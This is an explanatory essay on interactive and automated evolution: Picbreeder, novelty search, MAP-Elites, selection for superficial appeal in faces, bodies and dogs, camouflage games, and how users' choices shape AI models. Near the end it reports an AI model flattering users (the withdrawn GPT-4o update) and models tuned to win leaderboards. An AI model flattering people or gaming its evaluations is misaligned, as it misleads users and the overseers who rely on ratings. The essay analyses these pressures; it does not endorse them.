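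The difference in size may also be partly due to NEAT, the algorithm that breeds these networks, which tends to add connections over time whatever the selector does. The copies had evolved for hundreds or thousands of generations, compared with one and 12 for the originals. For the hardest targets, the program's networks were smaller than the originals. In the runs that Woolley and Stanley illustrated, the final networks for the Butterfly and the Skull had between 22 and 34 connections, about half as many as the originals or fewer. The program got stuck well before its networks reached the size of the originals.

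### Hindsight and missing lineages

The results for Simple don't fit the stepping-stone explanation well. Simple came from a first generation of random images, so it had no ancestors for a program to discard, yet six of the 20 runs failed to reach it. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network and let the program adjust only the strengths of its five connections, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, in a median of 135 generations. Resemblance may have misled the program in the harder version too, but the program also had to find one particular picture among a huge number.

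People on Picbreeder never had to reach a preset target. They could stop at any picture they liked, and the researchers later chose the targets from those pictures. Their success in finding pictures they liked is therefore no reason to expect a search to reach those same pictures when they are set as targets.

People also struggle when they aim at a particular picture, as Dawkins found when he tried to breed his lost insects again. Woolley and Stanley called it virtually impossible for a person to breed the Skull again from scratch. They answered that the site's achievement is a steady supply of interesting pictures, not any one of them. That is reasonable, but testing it requires a different experiment, in which an automated search may also stop at anything recognisable and the researchers count what each method finds.

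Failed lineages are mostly missing from the record. People discuss the alien face only because it led to a different kind of image, and Picbreeder's statistics leave out abandoned sessions. We therefore don't know how many odd-looking images led nowhere, or how likely any given one is to turn out to be useful.

An ancestor's lack of resemblance to the Skull also doesn't prove that the ancestor was necessary. After 74 generations of mutation, an image would probably look unlike its distant ancestors even if someone had picked every parent at random, and users might have reached a skull through other images. A better test would examine each choice in the Skull's ancestry. If users repeatedly chose a parent that looked less like the final Skull than its siblings did, a search that selected for resemblance to the Skull would have discarded that parent. Picbreeder stored the images from each published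 session, so researchers could perhaps make this comparison, but Woolley and Stanley did not report one.

### Programs that keep many kinds of variant

An automated search can also keep variants for reasons other than resemblance to a target. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a variant's closeness to it reveals about the right direction. Novelty search therefore ignores the goal and rewards variants for behaving differently from others. It scores a variant *x* by its average distance from the *k* variants that behave most like it:

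novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) × the sum of the distances from *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours

A common test uses a simulated robot in a maze with some dead ends close to the exit. If a program rewards closeness to the exit, the robots evolve to drive into these dead ends and stay there. Some robots eventually get out if the program instead rewards them for finishing in new places.

In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) added a human selector to novelty search. The person picked promising robots and could then ask for ordinary offspring, a short novelty search or a short search for the goal. This combination solved the mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone. The mazes were designed to mislead a search for the exit, so these experiments don't show how often goals mislead searches elsewhere.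 Woolley and Stanley also noted that novelty search tends to get lost in very large search spaces.

Another method, MAP-Elites, sorts variants into categories and keeps the best one in each. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity (2019)* describes a version that bred pictures in 1,000 categories, taken from a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs. A picture competed only with others in its category, based on the network's confidence that it belonged there. Such a program could keep an alien as its best face and later replace its best car with one of the alien's offspring. Cars would be among its targets from the start, but it could still reach one through a face.

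In their review of earlier work, Earle and colleagues report that evolution toward a single Picbreeder image fails but adding this kind of search for diversity helps. Work on modular robots gives mixed support. In *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics (2020)*, robots evolved with MAP-Elites had ancestors that covered more of the search space than the ancestors of robots evolved with two other algorithms. The variety and quality of the ancestors also helped to predict how well the final robots performed. This evidence comes from many runs rather than a few striking family trees. But in *Quality and Diversity in Evolutionary Modular Robotics (2020)*, ordinary evolution toward a single goal produced robots that moved as well as those from MAP-Elites, so some problems evidently don't need such varied ancestors.

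### The same picture from a different network

Gradient descent, a standard method of training neural networks, is a stronger counterexample to the claim that people can find things only by not looking for them. It repeatedly adjusts all the connection strengths slightly to reduce the error. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, used it to train a network to draw the Skull, and the result looked identical to the original.

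The researchers who used gradient descent to reproduce the picture had two advantages over Picbreeder's users. They already had the finished picture, so they could train the network on the right colour for every pixel. They also gave it a fixed structure by rearranging the evolved network into regular layers, and they replaced its connection strengths with random ones. Gradient descent failed on the evolved network's original, irregular structure. It also worked on a more conventional kind of network, so its success didn't depend on the evolved network's unusual mix of functions.

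Kumar and colleagues then compared the two networks by drawing each node's activity as a picture. Left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers of the evolved network and persisted, whereas in the trained network it didn't appear until the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one connection at a time. In the evolved network, changing one connection opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, the changes distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. They called the trained network "fractured", because it handled the same feature separately in several places, and "entangled", because features that should have been independent affected one another.

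They printed selected examples of these changes but published the whole set. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images, though that makes only three images from a collection of thousands.

Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, had already found this kind of organisation in Picbreeder's networks. Canalization makes some kinds of change rare, which makes other, perhaps more useful kinds more likely. Human leg length, for example, varies a good deal from person to person, but one leg is rarely much longer than the other.

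Huizinga and colleagues found that networks in Picbreeder had entrenched the kinds of change that had often occurred in their lineages. The networks were also more modular than expected by chance, with groups of genes that interacted mainly with one another. They were more hierarchical too, with some genes affecting the whole picture and others only details.

Users may have selected for evolvability, the trait that Dawkins had to write into his biomorphs by hand, without ever seeing a network. In each generation they saw a screen of a picture's offspring, which gave them a good idea of how it varied. A user would probably give up without publishing anything if most mutations ruined the picture, but had a better chance of finding something worth publishing if mutations changed one feature at a time.

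Huizinga and colleagues found that images with better-organised networks tended to have more published descendants. They warned that this measure was noisy, because images on the front page attracted more branches whatever their quality. They also suggested that canalization may need a search with no overall goal, but they based this on a comparison with other simulations that differed from Picbreeder in many other ways.

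The difference inside the networks can affect how much they forget when retrained. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks on one part of a picture, first toward a variation such as an open mouth and then back to the original, and checked whether the rest of the picture survived. The evolved networks preserved it much better than networks trained from scratch by gradient descent. New networks also forgot less when trained to copy the evolved networks' internal patterns, which suggests that the internal organisation was responsible.

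The comparison favoured the evolved networks in one respect, because Lehman and Stanley used a variation that the evolved Skull could already make by changing a single connection. They claimed an advantage only for changes that suit a network's existing organisation.

Good organisation may not require a search without a goal either. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw Picbreeder's Butterfly by gradient descent while a second network rewarded it for regular internal patterns. The trained network drew nearly the same picture as one trained the ordinary way, but its internal patterns were more symmetrical. They judged these patterns by eye and measured improvements only on a separate arithmetic task.

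### AI models in place of the users

Humans selected Picbreeder's original networks, which started small, grew and evolved by random mutation, while the networks trained to copy them had none of these features. Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site with AI models as its users, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that they could keep the mutation and growth and change only the selector. Each version of the experiment ran for 2,000 sessions, with one image published per session, and the researchers repeated it six times from different random starts.

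At the start of a session, a model saw 100 published images, 20 each from the top-rated, best new, most branched, latest and random images. It branched one of them or began with new random images. It then chose parents for 20 generations and could change the mutation strength or switch between colour and greyscale. At the end, it published one image with a title. Other copies of the model rated the collection from time to time.

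Earle and colleagues describe the models as having no explicit objective, but they instructed the models to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects". This goal is much broader than aiming at one skull, but it gave every model a common purpose, which Picbreeder as a whole did not have.

When the models could publish whenever they liked, they published one near-copy after another, even when the researchers warned them not to, because they treated each small variation as worth sharing. The researchers fixed this by making every session 20 generations long, but this also removed differences in session length that may have mattered, since human sessions ranged from one generation to 765.

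The researchers scored each collection in four ways. The object score measures how closely the best-matching images depict 1,824 common objects, according to another AI model. Visual spread measures how much the images differ, and caption spread how much written descriptions of them differ. Tree balance measures how evenly the family tree of published images branches. It is low when selectors keep branching from the same few images, but higher isn't always better, because purely random branching produces very balanced trees. In the default version, a model could see one previous step of its session, had no assigned personality and made all its own choices.

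| Selector | Object score | Visual spread | Caption spread | Tree balance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model, default version | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| A quarter of choices random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Memory of the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
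| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Picbreeder's human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

Without random choices, the models filled their collections with dozens of slight variations on the same forms, such as foxes and fishbones. Adding some randomness reduced this repetition but made the images less sharp. The models still branched from the same few images nearly as often, so the images looked more varied but remained closely related.

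Models with no memory of earlier steps often published duplicates, and showing them one earlier step largely prevented this. Longer memories didn't bring steady improvement. With ten steps, several runs produced large numbers of almost photographic soda cans seen from above. The researchers suspected that the models were reinforcing aims they had set themselves earlier in the session. The images became more varied again when the models remembered the whole session, but the researchers had also told those models to explain what was new about each publication, which may have mattered more than the added memory.

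Personalities were short instructions that gave a model a particular taste. One model, told to search for the dry red of terracotta clay, published many nearly identical red squares. With only ten personalities, a model could usually find its own earlier work among the 100 images on display and build on it. With 1,000, it more often had to start from an image that suited a different personality, as Stanley did when he branched the alien. The collection became much more varied, but noisy patterns that depicted nothing made up 10–20% of it.

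The human collection has the highest visual spread and ties for the highest object score. Earle and colleagues also thought it looked more refined than the models' collections. The scores don't fully reflect this impression, since 100 personalities matched the human object score and 1,000 personalities slightly exceeded the human caption spread, partly by producing noise. They proposed studies with human judges but did not have independent judges compare the collections without knowing who had made them.

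The researchers also compared the ancestors of two similar cars. The car that people bred descended from a face, an eye and a frog, while the models' car descended from an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. The researchers suggest that people take larger leaps in meaning than the models do. One pair of cars can't establish that, but the models' lineage shows that a car can descend from things closely related to cars.

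### Old variants, many goals and human taste

Picbreeder's record supports the narrow claim that a search by resemblance would very probably have discarded some ancestors, such as the early forms of the Eye. Aiming at a picture can also fail for other reasons, as with the Simple target, and it can succeed, as with gradient descent. It is still unknown how common true stepping stones are among all valued images.

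The Picbreeder results combine the effects of keeping old variants, having many goals and using human judgement. Keeping old variants made the car possible, because the alien face was still there when someone with another purpose found it. But keeping old variants isn't enough by itself. When Earle and colleagues made every choice at random, their program still saved every published image and could branch any of them, yet its object score was among the lowest.

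The personality experiments are the best evidence for the effect of many goals, because the underlying model and the rules of the site stayed the same. Assigning 1,000 personalities instead of none closed about three-quarters of the gap in visual spread between the models and the human users, although noisy images account for some of the gain. MAP-Elites also pursues many goals at once, and it needs no human selectors while it runs.

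The effect of human taste is harder to isolate. In the mazes, a person's choices made novelty search several times faster. Earle and colleagues also examined a rough skull bred by one of the smaller Gemini models. When they changed its connections one at a time, the picture changed smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, whereas the skull from gradient descent had broken up. But they found no connection that simply opened the mouth or closed an eye, as some did in the skull people had bred. Gradual breeding may therefore be enough to make a network change smoothly, and human choice may add the changes that people find meaningful. The evidence is only one skull bred by a model and one bred by people, and the two differed from the start.

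A more direct experiment would have people breed pictures on two versions of the same site, one that keeps every published image and one that deletes all but the current favourites. Websites where people vote on a single population discard old variants, but they also combine everyone's choices, so researchers can't use them to separate the two effects.

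## Why people's choices favour superficial appeal

People can guide a search only by what they notice. A Picbreeder user sees all of a picture before choosing it, but someone buying a puppy sees its coat and face, and learns about its joints, temperament and lifespan over the next ten years or so. If buyers decide which dogs breed, traits visible at the sale have an advantage over traits that show later.

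A trait is superficially appealing if it improves a selector's immediate judgement of something but wouldn't make them value it more if they knew more about it. This definition compares two judgements by the same person, so it applies only when there is more to learn after the first. For the puppy, the second judgement might be whether the owner would choose a dog like that again ten years later.

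### Drift, error and honest taste

A population shifts toward superficial appeal because people choose the more appealing variants, so the shift is selection and not random drift. Repeating the process would help tell the two apart. If ten groups of breeders started with similar dogs and the dogs' eyes grew larger in all ten, selection would be the likely cause. Under drift, eyes would grow in some groups and shrink in others.

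Mistaken choices favour superficial appeal when people consistently take an appealing trait for a sign of quality. A buyer who thinks large eyes show that a puppy is healthy will favour large eyes every time. The offspring inherit the eyes, and the next buyer may make the same mistake. A surrogate selector can similarly overrate repeated notes in one generation of tunes after another. Other errors, such as confusing two puppies from the same litter, favour no particular trait and only add noise, even when there are many of them.

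People may also like something for its surface, and in art the surface may be what matters. A Picbreeder user who learns that a picture of a butterfly comes from a very simple network will probably like it just as much, so the weak correlation between the site's ratings and the complexity of its networks is not evidence of shallow taste. Similarly, a buyer may know that flat-faced dogs often struggle to breathe and still want one. Because knowing this doesn't change the buyer's mind, the flat face is not superficial appeal for that buyer on this definition, though the harm to the dog is a good reason to object to the choice.

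Asking people for their reasons won't always settle which case applies. *Evolving Line Drawings* (1993) notes that a user of interactive evolution need not state or even understand her criteria, as long as she can apply them. Its example is a system by Caldwell and Johnston in which a crime victim rates computer-generated faces by their likeness to a suspect. A victim might unknowingly favour faces that look sinister. Comparing those faces with a photograph of the culprit would later reveal this, but few uses of interactive evolution have such a clear check.

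### How selection divides the gain

Superficial traits can take most of the benefit of selection even when the selector has no bias toward them. Suppose a selector gives each variant a judged appeal *A* with two parts:

*A* = *V* + *S*

Here *V* is hidden quality, which the selector would still value if they knew more, and *S* is surface appeal, which affects only the immediate judgement. The selector perceives only the total of *V* and *S*. Offspring inherit both exactly.

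The selection intensity, *i*, is the number of standard deviations by which the parents' average appeal exceeds the population's. If appeal follows a bell curve in a large population, breeding from the best 38% gives an intensity of about 1. The effect on each part follows in four steps:

1. The variance of appeal is Var(*A*) = Var(*V*) + Var(*S*) + 2 Cov(*V*, *S*). The covariance is positive if variants with a good surface tend to have high quality, and negative if they tend to have low quality.
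2. The parents' average appeal exceeds the population's by *i* × √Var(*A*).
3. Each extra unit of appeal brings, on average, Cov(*V*, *A*) / Var(*A*) extra units of quality. Because *A* is the sum of *V* and *S*, Cov(*V*, *A*) equals Var(*V*) + Cov(*V*, *S*).
4. Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3 gives the change in quality. The same reasoning gives the change in surface.

change in *V* = *i* × (Var(*V*) + Cov(*V*, *S*)) / √Var(*A*)

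change in *S* = *i* × (Var(*S*) + Cov(*V*, *S*)) / √Var(*A*)

These changes are the covariance term in Price's equation. The other term is zero because copying is exact. In 1979, Russell Lande published a version for any number of traits.

Suppose quality has a variance of 1, surface has a variance of 4, and the two are unrelated. The variance of appeal is 1 + 4 = 5, so its standard deviation is 2.24. With a selection intensity of 1, quality rises by 1 / 2.24 = 0.45 and surface by 4 / 2.24 = 1.79. One fifth of the gain in appeal comes from quality, even though the selector values a unit of quality as much as a unit of surface, because surface accounts for four fifths of the variance in appeal.

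Now suppose that variants with a good surface tend to have low quality, with a covariance of −1.5 between the two. The variance of appeal is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, and its square root is 1.41. Quality changes by (1 − 1.5) / 1.41 = −0.35 and surface by (4 − 1.5) / 1.41 = 1.77, so appeal still rises, by 1.41.

| Covariance of quality and surface | Change in quality | Change in surface | Change in appeal |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
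| 1 | 0.76 | 1.89 | 2.65 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| −1.5 | −0.35 | 1.77 | 1.41 |

Surface improves by a similar amount in every row, so someone who watched only the surface couldn't tell whether quality was rising or falling. Quality falls once the covariance drops below −Var(*V*), which is −1 in this example.

Selection by itself creates some negative covariance between quality and surface. A variant with a poor surface becomes a parent only if its quality is high, so the two tend to offset each other among the parents. But if quality and surface start out unrelated, this effect is never strong enough to make quality fall. With exact copying, quality still accounts for one fifth of each generation's gain. A covariance of −1.5 must have another cause, such as a gene that improves an animal's looks but harms its health.

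The change in quality also depends on what the selector can perceive. In the population with a covariance of −1.5, a selector who gave surface half as much weight would raise quality by 0.35 instead of lowering it by 0.35. A selector who couldn't perceive quality and judged only by surface would lower quality by 0.75.

Living things rarely inherit traits so exactly. Van Etten selected plants by flower diameter for four generations in *Artificial selection for flower size in Brassica rapa reveals moderate heritability*. By the end, the selected lines differed by 90% in average flower size. The heritability was 0.25, so offspring kept about a quarter of their parents' advantage. If quality and surface both had that heritability, the loss of 0.35 would shrink to about 0.09 per generation. If only quality did, and the two parts were unrelated, quality's share of the gain would fall from a fifth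 to about 6%.

Van Etten selected her plants only for flower size, but their flowering time, seed production and total mass also changed. Darwin had earlier described the same effect in pigeons, where birds with short beaks also had small feet.

### Faces and bodies bred by rating

This arithmetic comes from the genetics of breeding, and interactive evolution has tested only part of it. Experiments in which people bred faces and bodies on screens show which appearances people favour. They can't show whether health suffers as a result, because a drawn face has no health for a rater to learn about later. The evidence that hidden qualities suffer comes from living animals. Much of the evidence on attractiveness comes from psychologists who showed people prepared pictures and didn't use their choices to breed new ones.

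Victor Johnston, a biopsychologist at New Mexico State University, evolved female faces with Melissa Franklin in 1993 and later put the method on the web. According to Discover's *Isn't She Lovely* (2000), the web version began with 16 random computer-generated faces of white women. Visitors rated each face from one to nine, and the program crossed and mutated the faces, giving more offspring to those with higher ratings. After 10,000 people had taken part, the winning face was what researchers call hyperfemale, which means it exaggerated the differences between women's faces and men's. Such a face has larger eyes, fuller lips, a smaller nose and a narrower jaw than the average woman's.

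One winning face from one population is limited evidence, because drift may have fixed some of its features, but other experiments support the same conclusion. David Perrett, a psychologist at the University of St Andrews, blended photographs of women whom people had rated as attractive. When he exaggerated the differences between this blend and an average female face, people liked the result even more. In *Effects of sexual dimorphism on facial attractiveness* (1998), British and Japanese people also preferred feminised female faces to average ones, and the preference was stronger for faces from their own population.

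The psychologist Judith Langlois disagreed. In her own work, 300 judges had found averaged faces more attractive than most of the faces that went into them. She argued that Perrett's result came from forcing people to choose between two faces. When she let people rate similar faces from one to five, she found no significant difference in the ratings, and people told her that the two faces looked like twins.

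Her objection doesn't apply to Johnston's web experiment in the same way, since his visitors gave ratings. It also matters less for breeding than for a single comparison, because a program that breeds from people's choices can add up slight preferences over many generations, including ones that a five-point scale can miss.

Langlois also argued that if extremes made faces beautiful, people with tiny jaws would be the most beautiful of all. This is a good argument against a preference that grows without limit, but people could still prefer a jaw slightly smaller than average. *The influence of leg-to-body ratio, arm-to-body ratio and intra-limb ratio* (Versluys, Foley and Skylark, 2018) found a limited preference of this kind when American women judged male figures. They preferred legs about half a standard deviation longer than average for the body, and arm length made no difference. If such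 raters bred male figures, the legs would probably lengthen a little and then stop lengthening.

Preferences for male faces also do not fit a general rule of exaggeration. According to Discover, women judged men with very masculine faces to be aggressive and uncaring. In a study by Perrett and Japanese colleagues, women preferred more masculine faces around ovulation than at other times, but even the faces they preferred then were 8% more feminine than the male average.

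The biologist George Williams suggested in 1992 that a taste for exaggeration could be a by-product of a moderate preference that protects against a serious mistake. If immature male birds have shorter tails than mature ones, for example, a female who prefers tails longer than average will seldom choose an immature mate. She would also favour longer tails among adults, where length may no longer indicate maturity. The appeal would then be superficial, because the cue would keep attracting selectors after it had stopped being informative.

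In *The multivariate evolution of female body shape in an artificial digital ecosystem*, Brooks, Shelly and colleagues (2015) bred whole digital bodies in an online project called BodyLab. They took measurements from 20 American women and made small random changes to 24 traits, such as waist girth and leg length. Each generation contained 120 bodies with grey skin. A few thousand people rated their attractiveness, and the program bred from the higher-rated half without crossover, so every family descended from one woman.

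Over seven rounds of selection, ten of the 24 traits changed by more than one standard deviation. The average body became more slender, with a narrower waist and longer legs. Part of this change came from selection among the original women. Rob Brooks wrote in The Conversation's *Is there really a single ideal body shape for women* that the families of the heaviest women disappeared within the first few generations. Later changes depended more on new mutations.

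The bodies did not all move toward one exaggerated ideal. More families survived than Brooks and his colleagues would have expected if people found only one shape attractive. Bodies in the five longest-lasting families started slender and became curvier, with larger busts. A narrow waist predicted attractiveness better than the waist-to-hip ratio, which earlier researchers had emphasised.

About 60,000 people rated the bodies, and their tastes were broadly similar. But a rating of a grey figure is a narrow measure of human attraction. Honi Soit, a student newspaper in Sydney, criticised the project for reducing the choice of a mate to a seven-point scale. The way a program displays bodies can also change which ones people prefer. Versluys and Skylark (2017), in *The effect of leg-to-body ratio on male attractiveness*, found that women preferred male legs slightly shorter than average in silhouettes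 and slightly longer in detailed images. Leg length influenced their ratings most when the figures were grey.

BodyLab also removed links between traits that exist in real bodies. Legs could lengthen while arms stayed the same, and waists could shrink while thighs grew. Slenderness and health are related in a living person, so selecting for one would affect the other. Because bodies on the screen could become thinner without becoming ill, raters had no chance to discover any harm from selecting for thinness.

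Ratings of real body weight suggest how choosing by looks might work against health. In *The Body and the Beautiful*, Brierley, Kevin Brooks and colleagues (2016) reviewed earlier studies of body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. In these studies, people's idea of the healthiest index for women was close to medical guidelines, but they found a significantly lower one most attractive. The same kind of person can therefore recognise a healthy weight and still choose a less healthy one when asked about looks.

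The gap between what people find attractive and what is healthy may be small. *Shape of You* describes a preference that peaks at an intermediate body weight and may broadly follow health and fertility. In one experiment it cites, women preferred a female body mass index of about 18.9, just inside the usual healthy range of 18.5 to 25. Men preferred slightly leaner women.

### Pigeon fanciers and dog buyers

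Animal breeders can push a trait further than raters of digital bodies because they have many more generations to work with. In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin quoted a saying that pigeon fanciers "do not and will not admire a medium standard, but like extremes". Some breeders of tumbler pigeons chose birds with longer and longer beaks, while others chose shorter and shorter ones. Both groups were making beaks more extreme, but the average length across all tumblers might hardly have changed.

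Chicks use their beaks to break out of the egg. Darwin passed on a report that among the best short-beaked tumbler pigeons, more chicks died in the egg than got out, so fanciers helped them hatch. As in the earlier example, the covariance was negative, because the beaks that fanciers preferred reduced survival. These birds show that selecting for looks can damage another trait. But the fanciers plainly knew about the harm and kept breeding for short beaks, so their choices reflected what they really wanted.

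People who buy dogs may know less about the drawbacks. *Fashion vs. Function in Cultural Evolution* (Ghirlanda, Acerbi and colleagues, 2013) tested whether breeds became popular because they made good pets, using American Kennel Club registrations of more than 50 million dogs of about 150 breeds from 1926 to 2005. Popularity could change quickly. Registrations of Irish setter puppies rose from about 2,500 in 1961 to over 60,000 in 1974, then fell to about 3,000 by 1986.

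The researchers measured behaviour with a questionnaire that had 14 scales, covering traits such as trainability, aggression toward the owner and fear of strangers. They left out breeds with fewer than 20 dogs in the data and compared the remaining 8,645 dogs, from 80 breeds, with the registrations. They measured popularity by total registrations, average yearly change, how fast registrations rose before a peak, and how fast they fell after it.

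The researchers tested 56 correlations between breeds' behaviour and their popularity. Two were statistically significant at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce about three. None was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Lifespan also had no significant correlation with popularity in the 67 breeds with lifespan data.

Breeds differed considerably in all these respects, so buyers could have chosen between them on that basis. In surveys of owners, for instance, typical lifespan ranged from 6.3 to 14.3 years across breeds. The behaviour scores were recent and the registrations went back to 1926, but the result was the same when only registrations from 1996 to 2005 were used.

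Among 43 breeds, those with more inherited disorders tended to be more popular, as measured by total registrations. The typical breed had about 32 known disorders, with a range from 10 to 77.

Vets and researchers see more dogs of popular breeds, so they may discover more of those breeds' disorders. Popularity may also cause disorders if breeders meet a sudden demand by using a few closely related parents. Neither explanation requires buyers to be attracted to the disorders or to traits that accompany them, so a link between popularity and disorders doesn't by itself show that buyers prefer unhealthy dogs.

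Some disorders come from selection for looks. The researchers who compiled the list of disorders separated those caused or worsened by breed standards from those with no known connection to the standards. Ghirlanda and colleagues counted both kinds together, so their correlation doesn't measure the harm done by the standards alone. Breeds with more disorders lost popularity between 1996 and 2005, although the number of disorders explained only about 10% of the differences in how popularity changed.

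Ghirlanda and colleagues concluded that fashion mattered more than function. Their results are good evidence that buyers neglected health and temperament, but they don't show what buyers selected instead. If people mostly copied one another, breed popularity could have changed by random drift. *Dog Movie Stars and Dog Breed Popularity* notes that random copying can explain why a few fashions are common and most are rare. But some trends continue in the same direction for many years, which random copying generally doesn't predict. Films have also affected demand, and they can make a breed popular without changing how any dog looks.

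Registrations also track choices among breeds, while a fancier chooses parents within one breed. Both kinds of choice can neglect hidden traits. According to *The Welfare of Dogs as an Aspect of the Human–Dog Bond*, often only a minority of a breed's fanciers are still guided by the work it originally did. Once people stop testing whether their dogs can herd, herding ability no longer affects which ones they breed. The ability may then drift, or decline if it conflicts with the look they want.

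### Removing what people can see

In the examples so far, people chose the variants they liked. In *Interactive Evolution of Camouflage* (2011), the programmer Craig Reynolds instead described a game in which a person acts as a predator hunting for prey and removes the variants they notice. The program showed ten patterned discs on a textured background, such as a photograph of leaves or pebbles. The person clicked on the five most conspicuous discs, and the program replaced them with offspring of the survivors.

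The patterns, like Sims's pictures, came from nested expressions. Reynolds repeated the step about 2,000 times. Discs that stood out kept disappearing, and the remaining ones came to resemble the background. The player never chose a disc for being well hidden, and didn't even have to find the best-hidden ones.

Each step replaced only part of the population, so steps can't be compared directly with the ten or twenty generations that Takagi thought people would tolerate. In a later version, *evo_camo_game*, Reynolds (2021) showed three discs at a time and removed one, from a default population of 120. At that rate, 2,000 steps replace the equivalent of the whole population about 17 times, which is within Takagi's range.

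Hancock and Troscianko (2022), in *CamoEvo*, measured the effect in a similar system. Volunteers had 15 seconds to find and click on a patterned triangle in a photograph. Triangles that took longer to find had a better chance of breeding, so the program used a behavioural signal. The researchers bred nine populations of 24 triangles for 15 generations, with three populations each on scrub, leaf litter and spring vegetation.

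The triangles became significantly harder to find on all three backgrounds, though the improvement was slower on vegetation. Computer measurements showed that the triangles had moved closer to the background in average brightness and colour. Fatigue may also have slowed the volunteers, since each population took about 360 searches, but it can't explain the whole effect.

Camouflage suggests a problem for any selector who removes faults. If people reject variants with visible faults, the remaining faults will mostly be hard to see. Suppose 100 variants include 20 with a visible fault and 20 with an equally serious hidden fault. Inspectors remove 90% of the variants with the visible fault and 10% of those with the hidden fault, then fill the gaps with copies of the survivors.

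| Variants | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound | 60 | 75 | 78.5 |
| Visible fault | 20 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Hidden fault | 20 | 22.5 | 21.2 |

After one round, the inspectors see only an eighth as many faults as before. The total has fallen much less, from 40 to 25, and hidden faults have become slightly more common because copies of the survivors replaced the variants with visible faults.

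In the second round, hidden faults begin to decline, because inspectors still catch a few of them and never remove sound variants. The comparison with camouflage fails here because every disc in Reynolds's game is prey, so there are no sound variants to take over, and the discs that survive must be hard to see. Removing visible faults favours hidden ones, but that isn't enough to make hidden faults spread at the expense of sound variants.

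For that to happen, the hidden fault needs some advantage of its own. If it makes a variant 20% more likely to breed, perhaps by improving the surface, and inspectors remove 10% of the faulty variants, the rest still leave 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as many offspring per original faulty variant as sound variants do. The fault will then spread even though everyone involved is trying to remove faults.

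Inspectors can also learn. In experiments described in Nautilus, Jolyon Troscianko had people search for camouflaged targets on a touch screen and found that some patterns that are hard to spot at first may be easy to learn. Hancock and Troscianko expect predators to learn common patterns sooner, which would favour rare ones and prevent any single pattern from staying best.

In *Coevolution of Camouflage*, Reynolds (2023) replaced the human player with a population of 40 predators, which are neural networks that learn to find prey. In each step, three predators receive the same picture of three disc-shaped prey, and each predicts the position of the most conspicuous one. If the best prediction lands on a disc, that disc dies. The predator with the worst prediction may starve if it missed every disc and has succeeded in fewer than 40% of its last 20 hunts. If it starves, a new predator bred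 from the others replaces it.

As each population improves, it creates selection pressure on the other, so a disc that fools the current predators may not fool later ones. But this works because the program has a record of where every disc is and can detect when a predator misses one. A person who inspects dogs for inherited disorders usually has no record of which dogs have them, and may learn of a missed disorder only when a grown dog falls ill.

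## How users select AI models and how far this resembles breeding

Most people who use AI models choose among existing ones, much as a buyer chooses a puppy. Developers decide what to train next, which is closer to a dog breeder deciding which animals mate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the training process as the most salient selection pressure on today's models. It adds that developers and users also replace models according to how they perform after release, and that this could matter more in future.

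### Four channels from users to models

Users' choices reach later models through ratings, live tests, public leaderboards and adoption.

| Channel | What varies | What developers copy | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings used in training | Answers to the same prompt | The tendency to give the preferred kind of answer | Paid raters, and users who click on a thumb or a star |
| Live tests | Candidate versions of one product | The winning version, often as the starting point for the next | Users through their behaviour, and the developer who picks the measure |
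| Public leaderboards | Models from different developers | Whatever seems to have won votes | Volunteers who compare answers |
| Adoption and return visits | Whole products, including their price and speed | Methods and data behind a successful product | Users, and employers who buy on their behalf |

Ratings have the most direct effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model, a kind of surrogate selector, to predict the rankings. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The raters are often contractors, but ordinary users can take part. OpenAI, for example, drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks when it trained the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 because the model flattered people.

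In a live test (A/B test), the developer randomly assigns users to different versions and compares a measure such as the number of messages. Because the assignment is random, the test gives good evidence that the change in the product caused any difference in the measure, but it can't show whether the developer picked a sensible measure.

On a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes, using the same kind of formula that gave the chance of picking the better of two flowers. Because a leaderboard doesn't reproduce models, it influences later ones only if developers imitate the winners or tune their own models to win. Tuning to win can distort the ranking.

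Adoption has the loosest connection to reproduction. In *Galactic Arms Race*, a weapon's share of the shots players fired directly affected its chance of becoming a parent. A chatbot with twice as many users doesn't leave twice as many descendants, though it may bring in the money and data to build a successor. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will at first keep deciding which systems get computing power, and therefore which lineages grow, even once AI systems help to design their successors.

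### Chai's experiment with engagement

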